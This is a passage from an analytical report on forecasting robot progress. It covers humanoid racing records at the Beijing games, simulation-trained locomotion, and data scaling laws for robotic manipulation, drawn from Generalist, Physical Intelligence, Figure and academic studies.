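The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the poor result for exponentials in the Step And Wait study. A unit cost can fall whenever a manufacturer improves any material or process, while the resolution of the best monitor on sale changes only when a higher-resolution one is released. Robotics has both kinds of measure. Average success over hundreds of tasks should move more smoothly than the record on one task, and robot prices may be more predictable than either.

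In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) measured performance in 28 technological fields and still found good exponential fits in all of them. But a good fit over decades does not rule out steps. An exponential fitted to yearly data from years 10 to 39 of the invented series of S-curves has an r² of about 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A company that relied on such a fit to choose when to buy robots could be badly wrong about any particular three-year period.

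More frequent tests could distinguish between the two models. On a scale with no maximum, such as the logarithm of the odds of success, steady exponential growth would produce equal gains each year. In the invented series, 86% of the gain between years 20 and 30 came between years 22 and 26. Robot tests would need hundreds of trials each time to limit the effect of chance. They should also include disappointing results, because a chart of records can never fall and so tends to look like a staircase even when the underlying progress is smooth.

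RoboDojo scores for the versions Physical Intelligence built between π0 and π0.5 would help show whether most of the gain came from one change or from dozens of small ones.

Researchers could also train an older method with today's data, computing power and robots. If it nearly matched the newest method, most of the progress would have come from the accumulation of those resources. If it remained far behind, most of the progress would have come from the change of method, and forecasts would depend much more on when the next such change happens.

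## Why legged robots became fast so quickly

In August 2025, the fastest robot at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing ran 100 metres in 21.50 seconds. A year later, at the second Games, a robot ran it in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. That improvement could be a jump between plateaus, the steep part of an S-curve or an early stretch of an exponential. Which model fits depends mostly on what made the robots faster and whether it can happen again.

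### The races

News reports give several times for 2026 because Tiangong Ultra, a model from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, broke the 100-meter record three times in five days. It ran 9.39 seconds on Saturday 22 August, 8.86 on the Tuesday and 8.64 on the Wednesday, according to ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). The 9.39 came in a preliminary heat and the 8.64 in the final for large robots. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) calls Tuesday's race the repechage, a second-chance round, while Reuters calls it the semifinal.

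The same Global Times article puts the best 2025 time at "over 12 seconds". This is probably a mistake, since Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026) gives 21.50 seconds and Understanding AI also reports more than 20.

The table compares the best 100-metre time with winning times over longer distances. The 400-metre and 1,500-metre results come from Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter* (2026).

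| Race (2026) | Robot's time | Average speed | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 8.64 s | 11.6 m/s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 38.15 s | 10.5 m/s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 2 min 21.63 s | 10.6 m/s | about 3 min 26 s |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 7.0 m/s | 57 min 20 s |

Robots do not tire as people do, so Tiangong Ultra was as fast over 1,500 metres as over 400. It was slower in the half-marathon, partly because the roads had slopes and sharp turns. Heat and battery life also matter more over 21 km.

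The robots had more trouble stopping than running. Tiangong Ultra weighs 75 kg and can exceed 17 m/s, according to Reuters' interview with its lead developer in NDTV's *After Outrunning Usain Bolt, China's Robot Champion Races Towards Real-World Work*. The shortest possible stopping distance on flat ground is v²/(2μg), where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of grip. With a μ of 1, roughly that of good rubber on a dry track, a robot moving at 17 m/s needs about 15 metres to stop, even if it keeps its balance. The track had only a short run-off with a crash mat behind it. Several finalists, including the winner, hit the barrier, and staff carried almost all of them away on stretchers.

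Nobody seems to have published a count of falls at the Games. Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) describes robots collapsing as the starting pistol fired, and Hindustan Times' *What the robots are telling us* (2026) mentions a robot that lost a leg mid-sprint.

Beijing's humanoid half-marathons give a better idea of reliability, because reporters counted the finishers. On 19 April 2025, six of about 20 teams completed the course, and Fortune's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) reports that only four did so within the four-hour limit. Tiangong Ultra won in 2 hours 40 minutes. Caixin Global's *Beijing’s Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They’ll Be Back* (2025) recorded one fall and three battery changes during its run. On 19 April 2026, 47 of 102 teams finished, according to Caras y Caretas' *Sorprendente*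 (2026). The completion rate rose from about 30% to 46%, while the winning time improved much more.

People steered every robot in the 2025 race by remote control. In 2026, about 40% ran autonomously, including the winner, Lightning, made by the phone company Honor, according to The Straits Times' *China's humanoid robot race showcases robotics strides* (2026). Of the 47 finishers, 18 were autonomous and 29 remote-controlled, which implies that roughly 44% of the autonomous robots and 48% of the remote-controlled ones finished. So autonomy does not seem to have made finishing much less likely, although staff followed the autonomous robots in vehicles and could step in when, for example, a battery ran low.

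To encourage autonomy, the organisers multiplied remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2. A remote-controlled Lightning finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds, faster than the official winner, but its adjusted time was almost 58 minutes. It had crashed into a barricade less than 200 metres from the finish line and needed help to get up.

### Learning to run in simulation

X-Humanoid trained Tiangong Ultra's running programs in simulation. Training of this kind usually works as follows:

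1. Engineers give the simulator a description of the robot, including the size and mass of each part, the range of each joint and the strength of each motor.
2. A graphics processor (GPU) simulates thousands of copies of the robot at once. Each copy gets a command, such as "forwards at 2 m/s". Many times a second, the policy reads the robot's tilt and joint positions and decides how each joint should move next.
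3. The simulator scores each step. It rewards the robot for moving at the commanded speed and deducts points for jerky movements or stamping.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. All the copies share one policy, so a fall by one of them can improve the control of all the others.
5. The simulator varies friction, mass and motor strength at random between copies. A policy that works only on one kind of floor scores badly.
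6. As the policy improves, the simulator sets higher speeds or rougher ground.
7. Engineers load the finished policy onto a real robot, often with no further training.

A common formula for the speed reward is:

r = e^(−(v* − v)²/0.25)

Here v* is the commanded speed and v is the actual speed, both in metres per second. A robot moving at the commanded speed receives a reward of 1, one that is 0.5 m/s too slow receives 0.37, and one that is 1 m/s too slow receives 0.02. These partial rewards let the algorithm improve from the start, whereas the towel-folding policy described earlier got no reward until it finished a fold. But a robot that is 5 m/s too slow receives almost no reward, which is one reason to raise the commanded speed gradually.

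A floor is easier to simulate than cloth, but a gap between simulation and reality remains. When X-Humanoid's engineers tested a newly trained program on the competition track on the morning of the 100-metre final, it failed, although it had worked repeatedly in trials.

Researchers worked out most of this method on four-legged robots, years before the Beijing races. Earlier simulators modelled motors badly. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) recorded how real motors responded to commands, trained a small neural network to reproduce those responses, and added the network to the simulator. Their robot, ANYmal, then ran at 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than its previous record, and could get up after a fall.

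In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues trained ANYmal to walk over simulated rough ground without using cameras. The real robot coped with mud, snow and thick vegetation, none of which had been in the simulation. A year later, in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues cut training time drastically by simulating thousands of robots on a single GPU. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and 20 minutes for uneven ground.

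### One policy for a thousand bodies

Each of these policies controlled one type of robot. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) tested whether one policy could learn to walk in many bodies, and whether training it on more bodies would help it control new ones.

The researchers generated 1,012 simulated robots: 348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six. They varied the robots' proportions, the number of knees and how far each joint could bend. They first trained a separate expert policy for each robot, simulating 4,096 copies at a time. This took five days on 160 GPUs, or about 19 GPU-hours per robot. Each expert practised for roughly 2 billion time steps. If a time step lasts a fiftieth of a second, a common choice, that is about 15 months of non-stop walking.

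They then trained a single policy to imitate the experts. It receives a description of every joint along with the usual sensor readings, so it can control robots with different numbers of joints. They kept a fifth of the robots for testing only.

Training on all the available robot bodies instead of 5% of them could double the total reward on the test robots. For robots with four or six legs, the gains levelled off at around 100 training bodies. For humanoids, which are harder to balance, the gains were still growing at the largest number tested. The same method can therefore level off on an easier problem while still improving on a harder one.

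The final policy also controlled two real Unitree robots, the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid H1, without further training. When the researchers restricted one of the Go2's knees, it walked with a steady limp. The tests covered walking rather than sprinting, but a policy that adapts to new bodies could let engineers change a robot's legs without retraining it from scratch.

### What made the robots faster

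The basic training method was already several years old, so it cannot by itself explain the improvement between 2025 and 2026, but better use of it might. Tiangong Ultra ran a different program in each of its three races at the 2026 Games, and its time fell by 8% in four days, which is too short for a major redesign of its body. But Guo Yijie, who leads its development, estimated that the team had cut about half a second from its starting response by the semifinal. That accounts for nearly all of the improvement from 9.39 to 8.86 seconds, so little of that improvement came from faster running.

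Comparisons between teams suggest that the choice of robot matters more than each team's adjustments. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) reports that Tiangong robots entered by different teams finished in 9.39, 9.34 and 9.32 seconds in the preliminaries, all within 1% of one another. But these teams may have shared software as well as hardware. Honor's Lightning, which has a different body, ran 8.94 seconds on the Tuesday, within 1% of Tiangong Ultra's time that day. If two companies reached almost the same speed with different robots, the main causes are probably available to the whole industry.

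The winning time in the half-marathon fell by a factor of 3.2, which can be roughly split between improvements to an existing robot and the arrival of a new one. Tiangong Ultra's time fell from 2 hours 40 minutes to 1 hour 15 minutes, according to The Independent (Uganda)'s *Humanoid robots shatter human record, showcase autonomy at Beijing half marathon* (2026), which is a factor of 2.1. Lightning, the new robot, was faster by a further factor of 1.5.

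Even Tiangong Ultra's own improvement combined several causes. Guo told Zhang and Chen that his team had upgraded both hardware and software since the 2025 half-marathon (*Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*, 2026). The robot weighed 55 kg in April 2025 (TechNode, *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots*, 2025), 20 kg less than the 2026 sprinter of the same name.

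Better motors and cooling helped over long distances. *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that liquid cooling kept the main joints of some robots at around 60°C, down from 70–80°C, and that teams could change a battery in under 10 seconds without restarting the robot. Cooling should matter much less in a nine-second sprint, where the motors' peak force is more important. Some of these parts came from other industries. Drone makers created a market for small, powerful motors, electric cars did the same for batteries, and Honor adapted its cooling system from its phones.

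Falling prices probably helped indirectly. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400, or about 47% a year. The average also falls when a company sells more small models, so the price of any one model may have dropped less. Cheaper robots let a team test more aggressively, and X-Humanoid's engineers broke many of theirs. "Legs broke, waists broke," Guo said of the early development. During the Games, some engineers brought out backup machines while others repaired the damaged ones.

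Parts have also become easier to buy. In Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026), a maker of robot joints at a trade fair says it sold 95,000 in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026. Executives and researchers at the fair credited the industry's rise to China's supply chain rather than any single breakthrough. Some of them sell parts, so they have an interest in that explanation, but it fits the similar times of Tiangong Ultra and Lightning.

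The number of competitors also grew rapidly, from 280 teams at the 2025 Games to 666 in 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026). A larger field tends to have a faster winner even if the average robot is no better, but this effect is fairly small. If finishing times follow a bell curve, increasing the field from 20 entrants to 100 improves the expected best time by about 0.64 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 30 minutes, that would cut the winning half-marathon time by 19 minutes, but it fell by 110. The extra teams matter more if they bring new designs, as Honor did.

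Many of those designs are suited specifically to racing. Honor spent a year developing Lightning and gave it legs up to 95 cm long, modelled on those of elite runners. BNT's *The Chinese Robot's Record Sprint Shows the Advantages and Limits of Humanoids*, a Bulgarian summary of a Reuters analysis, says that X-Humanoid lightened parts of the torso and waist. Tiangong Ultra takes more than 50 short steps over 100 metres, compared with Bolt's 41, because longer steps would make it more likely to fall. The expert quoted by Live Science was probably referring to changes like these when discussing mechanical optimisation.

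None of these accounts separates the effect of hardware from that of software. X-Humanoid could do so by testing the 2025 and 2026 bodies on the same track, each with programs trained using each year's methods. The combined gain might not equal the sum of the separate gains, because a more aggressive running style may work only with stronger motors.

The most plausible explanation is that the competitions gave companies a reason to work on speed just when a mature training method and better, cheaper hardware were available. Before 2025 few teams had tried to build a humanoid sprinter, and at the first Games many were content to finish. Part of the improvement therefore came from working on a neglected problem for the first time, and that part cannot be repeated.

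### Extrapolating the 100 metres

The 2026 time was 40% of the 2025 time. Repeating that ratio gives 3.5 seconds in 2027, but other curves pass through the same two points equally well:

| Assumption | Time in 2027 |
|---|---|
| No change, as on a plateau | 8.6 s |
| Average speed follows a sigmoid with a ceiling of 12 m/s | 8.3 s |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 15 m/s | 6.9 s |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling of 20 m/s | 5.8 s |
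| Average speed rises by the same amount again | 5.4 s |
| Time falls by the same ratio again | 3.5 s |

The forecast also depends heavily on the starting figure. If the best time in 2025 had really been 12 seconds, the constant-ratio forecast for 2027 would be 6.2 seconds instead of 3.5.

Physics rules out some of the curves, or at least makes them very unlikely. A runner accelerates by pushing backwards on the ground, and friction limits how hard it can push before its feet slip. On flat ground the greatest average acceleration is μg, so the shortest possible time over a distance d from a standing start is:

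t = √(2d/(μg))

With a μ of 1, this comes to 4.5 seconds for 100 metres. That ignores air resistance and assumes the robot keeps accelerating until it crosses the line at about 160 km/h. A time of 3.5 seconds would need a μ of about 1.7, which might be possible with spikes, and a finishing speed of over 200 km/h. At its current step length, Tiangong Ultra would also need to take more than 14 steps a second, compared with about six in 2026.

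The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much the present robot could improve. If it kept its top speed of 17 m/s but accelerated as hard as a μ of 1 allows, it would reach top speed in 1.7 seconds, after about 15 metres, and finish in 6.8 seconds. Guo says the robot's heavy legs limit its early acceleration, so they are a clear target for improvement. A time well under 6.8 seconds would require a higher top speed, better grip or both.

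Repeating last year's improvement in the half-marathon gives an even less plausible result. The winner would finish in just under 16 minutes, averaging 80 km/h, which is faster than Tiangong Ultra's top sprint speed. According to Qianlong's *Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half-Marathon Opens Global Recruitment* (2026), the next race is on 18 April 2027. Timing errors are tiny compared with the uncertainty in most robot tests, so forecasters will learn a good deal about racing from a third result. That result will be hard to compare with the first two, though, if the rules or robot designs change again.

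### From the track to useful work

The races are good evidence that humanoid bodies have become stronger, faster and better at keeping cool, but weaker evidence about how well the robots cope with surprises. The winner of the 400-metre obstacle race took 4 minutes 11 seconds, an average of 1.6 m/s, which is a fast walk. That was more than six times as long as the best robot took on the flat, though different robots won the two races, so the obstacles may not account for the whole difference.

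Some racing technology should be useful elsewhere. Du Xiaodi, an engineer on Honor's winning team, argues in *China's humanoid robots storm past runners in the Beijing race* (The Nation, Thailand, 2026) that work on speed also improves cooling and structural reliability, which industrial robots need. In an internal test, X-Humanoid's smaller robot, Omni, climbed from the first floor of the company's headquarters to the 17th, which is closer to the work of a delivery or inspection robot than sprinting is.

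But running and climbing stairs don't test a robot's hands, which most physical work depends on. Unitree, which makes some of the most athletic humanoids, has worked with car factories since 2024. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, says its robots there still do only simple assembly, work less efficiently than people and need retraining for each new task. X-Humanoid has also begun factory trials, in which a robot lifts 8–12 kg boxes onto shelves at an engine plant in Beijing. That robot, Tianyi 2.0, is a different model from X-Humanoid's record-breaking sprinter.

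## Whether more training data keeps improving manipulation

Some of the gains in robot racing came from companies starting to take a neglected problem seriously, which they can only do once. Manipulation would be easier to forecast if its gains came from something developers can keep adding, and the main candidate is training data. Data can drive steady progress only if each doubling keeps reducing failures and developers can keep doubling the amount they have.

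### Generalist's three models

Generalist released three robot foundation models between November 2025 and August 2026. It ran all the tests itself.

Generalist pretrained its November 2025 model, GEN-0, on 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and other workplaces. To measure the effect of data, it pretrained copies of the model on different amounts, then trained them further on 16 sets of tasks. Copies with more pretraining data were better at predicting the next movement in recordings they had not trained on. Their error followed a power law, in which every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same percentage. Generalist uses the curve for planning, for example to predict the error with a billion recorded movements on a job that includes sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes.

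Model size also affected whether more data helped. Models with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) soon stopped improving, while those with 6 or 7 billion continued to improve. Anyone who had tested only the small model might have wrongly concluded that more data had stopped helping.

A lower prediction error need not mean fewer failed tasks. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) found that the average error in a robot's movements did not reliably track its success rate. But in Generalist's blind comparisons on real robots, more pretraining also raised success rates. Its best results, up to 99% on some tasks, also needed more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves.

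GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with over 500,000 hours of pretraining data. As with GEN-0, all of it came from people wearing cheap recording devices, and none from robots. Generalist then used about an hour of robot data for each task. It compared success rates on three tasks:

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
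| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Extra data probably explains only a small part of the jump in success rate from 64% to 99%. The amount of data roughly doubled, which at the average rate in the academic studies described below would have cut failures only from 36% to about 30%. Generalist also changed its pretraining methods, added reinforcement learning and human guidance, and found better ways to run the finished model. It says some other tasks fell short of 99%.

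GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row and packed more than 1,800 blocks in a row, which is stronger evidence of reliability than a short video. If those runs were typical, we can be 95% confident that the robot fails on less than 3.4% of T-shirts and 0.2% of blocks. If Generalist picked its best runs, the true failure rates could be higher.

In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* tested how little teaching a robot needs for ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. The average success rate was 59% after a single demonstration with no further training, and 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of recordings (about 50 demonstrations). The ten steps changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15%, which fits Generalist's comparison of such teaching to a reminder. The success rates are lower than GEN-1's, but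 the tasks were different and GEN-1 had far more task-specific training.

GEN-1.5's prediction error was still falling after more than eight months of pretraining, and Generalist says it does not yet see where the curve will level off. But its engineers changed the model's architecture and training algorithm during that time, and some of those changes brought sudden gains, so the curve reflects better methods as well as more data.

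Generalist's data has also grown closer to linearly than exponentially. In November 2025 the company was adding about 10,000 hours a week. Five months at that pace would bring the total to roughly 490,000 hours, close to the figure it gave in April. At the same pace, the next doubling would take about a year and the one after that two years. Under a power law, error falls exponentially only if the data grows exponentially, as an earlier section showed.

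### Scaling laws across many experiments

Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, looked for similar patterns in 327 papers. Only 13% of the papers tested how results changed with the amount of data, the size of the model or computing power. For each experiment with at least three amounts of data, Sartor and Thompson fitted this curve:

failure rate = (A/D)^a + E

D is the amount of data, usually counted in demonstrations. E is a floor that more data cannot lower, and the exponent a sets how quickly failures fall. The table shows what their exponents imply if E is zero.

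| Experiments | Exponent | Data needed to halve failures | Data needed to cut failures tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks (15 experiments) | 0.389 | 6 times | 370 times |
| All 131 experiments, mean | 0.276 | 12 times | 4,200 times |
| All 131 experiments, median | 0.217 | 24 times | 41,000 times |
| Unfamiliar tasks (27 experiments) | 0.155 | 88 times | 2.8 million times |

More data helps much less on unfamiliar tasks, which matter most for a general-purpose robot. If data doubled every six months, failures would halve every 15 months on familiar tasks and every 39 months on unfamiliar ones. The second figure is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the exponent on unfamiliar tasks means halving failures could take from 25 to 1,600 times as much data. When Sartor and Thompson kept only the experiments that fitted their curve well, they estimated that it would take about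 25 times as much.

The last column of the table is an extrapolation, because the typical experiment covered only a tenfold range of data. The best success rates averaged 67%, so these experiments also provide little evidence about how a robot gets from 99% to 99.9%.

The fitted curves had a median r² of 0.93, which makes the evidence that failures follow a power law look stronger than it is. Many experiments tested only a few amounts of data, and a curve with three adjustable constants can pass through or close to almost any three points that bend the right way. Sartor and Thompson also left out experiments whose exponents fell outside the range from 0 to 1, including any in which extra data made the robot worse.

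They conclude that robots gain more from scaling than language models do, since the usual data exponent for language is only 0.076. This comparison is doubtful because the language figure describes errors in predicting text, while the robot figures describe failed tasks. As GEN-0 shows, robots have both kinds of error, and there is no reason to expect the two to fall at the same rate.

### Variety and quality

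In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues studied how adding new objects and environments to the training data affects robots trained on one task at a time. They found that this variety mattered much more than the number of demonstrations. According to Sartor and Thompson, the scaling exponents for the number of objects and environments ranged from 0.446 to 0.844. At those rates, two to five times as many objects or environments would halve the robot's shortfall in performance.

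In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence tested the effect of variety by training one version of their model without the most varied 20% of the robot data and another without a random 20%. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the one without the most varied data did much worse on short tasks that the company had not deliberately recorded.

Poor-quality data can be useful if it is labelled as poor. Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry recordings by speed and quality, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. Adding the worse recordings could make the robot worse when the data had no quality labels, but with labels the robot kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average recording got worse. At test time, the researchers could ask for a fast, high-quality performance.

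The labels also let π0.7 learn from earlier robots' attempts, including failures. When Ai and colleagues removed the recordings made while testing earlier models, performance fell on all four tasks they checked: two kinds of laundry, making espresso and building boxes. This is a small example of the loop in which robots generate data that improves later robots. However, these robots were working for researchers rather than paying customers, and some recordings came from models that the company had already trained intensively on the same tasks.

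Without further training for each task, the resulting model roughly matched Physical Intelligence's specialised models, including on three of Holson's tasks. It also folded shirts on a type of robot for which the company had no laundry recordings, succeeding 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, who were also folding shirts with that robot for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

π0.7 often succeeded on more than 90% of attempts at familiar tasks and on 60% to 80% at unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues warn that they cannot always tell what is unfamiliar. With a dataset this large, someone may have recorded a similar movement under another name.

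### Helix 2.5 in 30 unfamiliar homes

The humanoid maker Figure ran a larger test of transfer in September 2026. It took robots running its Helix 2.5 model into 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where the company had never collected data. The robots tidied toys, folded towels and made beds. They had trained on these three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new.

Figure compared two versions of the model with the same design and the same recordings of the three tasks. One started from random parameters, while the other was pretrained on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday work. The version without pretraining succeeded in 9% of trials. The pretrained version succeeded in 237 of 420, or 56%, according to Ifanr's *Figure Sends a Robot Empty-Handed into Strangers' Homes for the First Time* (2026).

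Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance, scored the trials blind and gave no partial credit. A robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, for example, or fold towels so that the corners met within an inch. Any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. For each chore, Figure used the same version of the model in every home.

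This is strong evidence that videos of people can help a robot work in new places, but weaker evidence that Index is better than other kinds of pretraining, because the comparison model had no pretraining. Most robot foundation models, including Figure's own Helix 02, start from a model already trained on images and text. A version of Helix 2.5 built that way might have scored well above 9%.

Figure also says it found a scaling law for transfer from people to humanoids. The 9% and 56% results can't establish one by themselves, because they only compare no pretraining with extensive pretraining, which doesn't show whether doubling the pretraining data again would help. They do show that the robots were far from ready for unsupervised housework. According to Market Business News, Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

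### The cost of precision

A robot in a factory may see the same parts every day but have to place them very accurately. Xu and colleagues measured how much data this takes. They trained a simulated arm to push a square peg into a hole and varied the clearance, the gap between the two, from 4 to 10 mm. They also tested stacking narrow blocks and rolling a ball to a target. In all three tasks, the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate fitted this rule:

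ln N = m/(P − c) + n

N is the number of demonstrations and P is the tolerance, which for the peg is the clearance. The constants m, n and c come from fitting the results, and c is the tightest tolerance the system can approach. As P gets close to c, the fraction m/(P − c) grows without limit, and N grows much faster because the fraction is in an exponent.

For the peg at a 50% success rate, Xu and colleagues give m = 8.59, n = 7.62 and c = 2.35 mm. At a clearance of 5 mm, ln N is 8.59/2.65 + 7.62, or about 10.9, so N is about 52,000. Other clearances give:

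| Clearance | Demonstrations for 50% success | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 6,300 | |
| 7 mm | 13,000 | 2 times |
| 6 mm | 21,000 | 1.7 times |
| 5 mm | 52,000 | 2.4 times |
| 4 mm | 370,000 | 7 times |
| 3 mm | 1.1 billion | 3,000 times |

The last row is outside the range that Xu and colleagues tested. The other rows show the shape of the curve better than the actual number of demonstrations needed. Xu and colleagues also fitted a separate curve of failures against the amount of data for each clearance, and the 4 mm curve implies roughly 50,000 demonstrations rather than 370,000. They extrapolated many of the values behind the precision rule from these curves, and did only one training run for each combination of data amount and clearance.

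Near the limit, changing the system can help far more than collecting data. Removing the robot's wrist camera raised c from 2.35 to 3.85 mm. Using clearer demonstrations lowered c from 2.35 to 1.27 mm. If m and n stayed the same, using clearer demonstrations would cut the number needed at 3 mm from 1.1 billion to about 290,000.

Xu and colleagues first generated demonstrations with a program that made small corrections at the edge of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. They replaced it with a program that pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time, and they kept just the successes. The robot learned more from these demonstrations, probably because the corrections in the original ones had made it hard to tell which movement should come next.

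Each system's precision therefore has a ceiling that looks like the top of an S-curve, but a better camera or better demonstrations can raise it. Xu and colleagues tested only imitation learning in simulation, so a real robot that can feel contact, or practise by trial and error, might follow a different rule.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, argues that robots are extremely short of training data. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read all the text used to train large language models. Robots have far less data, and he expects them to need more than language models do, because physical skill is more complex than language. He did not expect humanoids to become surgeons or household butlers within ten years.

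Most robot data has to be made from scratch. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) add in *Teach and Grow* that the possible combinations of physical conditions multiply. If an object's position, its material, the lighting, the clutter and the robot each came in ten varieties, there would be 100,000 combinations. A model does not need training data from every combination, but it needs enough to handle the ones left out.

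Goldberg doubts that the usual sources can close the gap:

- Remote control is slow, because eight hours of work produces only eight hours of data.
- Video does not record exactly how a person's hands moved, and it is hard to reconstruct three-dimensional movements from flat images.
- Simulation works well for running and acrobatics but has not worked for skilled use of the hands.

Wearable recorders partly avoid the first two problems. They capture hand movements as well as images, and people can work at close to normal speed without a robot. GEN-1's results show that such recordings can prepare a model for robots it has never controlled. But each hour of work still produces only an hour of data. Generalist's 500,000 hours amount to 57 years, and at 10,000 hours a week the company would need about 1,700 years to collect 100,000 years of data.

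Phone video is much faster to collect. Figure's *Introducing Index* says that people in more than 100 countries were uploading 4.9 years of video a day, before Figure removed duplicates and poor recordings. At that pace, Figure would reach 100,000 years of video in about 56 years. It plans to collect 100 times as much, which would shorten the time to about seven months but require more than four million weekly contributors at the current rate per person.

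Helix 2.5 is evidence against part of Goldberg's objection to video. Figure's *Project Go-Big* had already taught robots to navigate cluttered rooms using only videos of people. Helix 2.5 also handled objects, but it still needed separate recordings for each of its three chores. So robots appear to learn a good deal about homes and objects from video but still need demonstrations of the task.

The evidence on simulation is more limited. SimEX's coding agent used a rough simulation to develop its towel-folding routines, and Generalist showed GEN-1.5 a simulated demonstration that a real robot then followed. These results cover a few short tasks, and GEN-1.5 had learned its general skills from real recordings.

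The 100,000-year figure is a poor estimate of how much data robots need. An hour of video contains far more raw information than an hour of reading, although much of it is repetitive. The robots that now reliably fold boxes learned from less than a thousandth of Goldberg's total. His comparison is more useful as a warning that robotics cannot copy the growth of language models just by using existing data.

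Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data as they work. He cites Waymo's taxis and Ambi Robotics' package-sorting robots. Nie and colleagues aim to make each new skill easier to add. Their system uses a general AI model to turn a few demonstrations into separate, reusable routines, without retraining. They predict that future errors and the need for teaching will both fall along power laws as the robot accumulates useful experience, but they have not measured this.

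### Room to use more computing power

If data became plentiful, developers could use much more computing power. Epoch AI estimated that, as of August 2025, the largest manipulation models used only about 1% as much computing power for training as the leading AI models in other fields. That figure includes the power used to train any language or image model inside the robot model. The largest training run on robot data alone used about 10^23 operations, while training the chatbot Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26, or 5,000 times as many.

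Many of the strongest manipulation models come from companies that also train much larger AI models. Epoch AI therefore thinks these companies had enough chips but could not use them well, probably because they lacked data and suitable hardware. It suggests that robots could improve quickly if those limits eased.

The likely size of that gain is unclear. Sartor and Thompson found only one paper that tested the effect of computing power on manipulation, and its average exponent was 0.141. At that rate, 100 times as much computing power would cut failures roughly in half. Increasing data and model size together might do better.

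Catching up would also be a one-off gain, because robot developers could then increase their computing power only as fast as the rest of the AI industry. On Epoch AI's trend line, computing power for manipulation models grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to 2025, and at that pace a 100-fold increase takes about three years. Some of the gap may already have closed, since Tencent Technology's *Figure Rented 30 Homes to Test Its Robots on Housework* reports that Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power for Helix.

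### Compounding or one-off gains

More data keeps improving manipulation over the ranges researchers have tested, but the largest recent jumps came with new sources of data or new methods. Generalist's jump from GEN-0 to GEN-1 probably came mainly from new methods, since both models learned from the same kind of recording. Figure made a large new source of data useful by turning to phone video, and Physical Intelligence did the same by using failed attempts. Within any one source, the measured scaling laws imply that each additional hour of data helps less than the one before.

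The best evidence of compounding is that newer models need less data to learn a task. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task-specific data, and GEN-1.5 can learn a simple action from five minutes of recordings. But once five minutes of recordings is enough, reducing that further saves little time, and the robot's failure rate becomes the main obstacle.

Generalist could separate the effects of data and methods by training a model with GEN-1's methods on GEN-0's 270,000 hours of data. If that model still succeeded 95% of the time on the three tasks in the table, most of the gain would have come from the methods.

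Figure's plan to expand Index offers another test. If its dataset grew 100-fold and nothing else changed, Sartor and Thompson's exponent for unfamiliar tasks implies that the failure rate in new homes would fall from 44% to about 22%, and their overall average implies about 12%. Ordinary scaling therefore predicts a success rate of 78% to 88%. A much higher rate would suggest that something else had also improved, or that human video scales better than the data in earlier experiments.

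## Whether gains in general AI models carry over to robots

Scaling laws for manipulation describe how robots improve as companies collect more data about physical work. General AI models, which developers train mainly for tasks such as coding and office work, have been improving much faster than robots. If their gains carry over, robots could improve sharply without new demonstration data, and the past trend in robotics would be a poor guide to the next few years.

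### Why the link was weak

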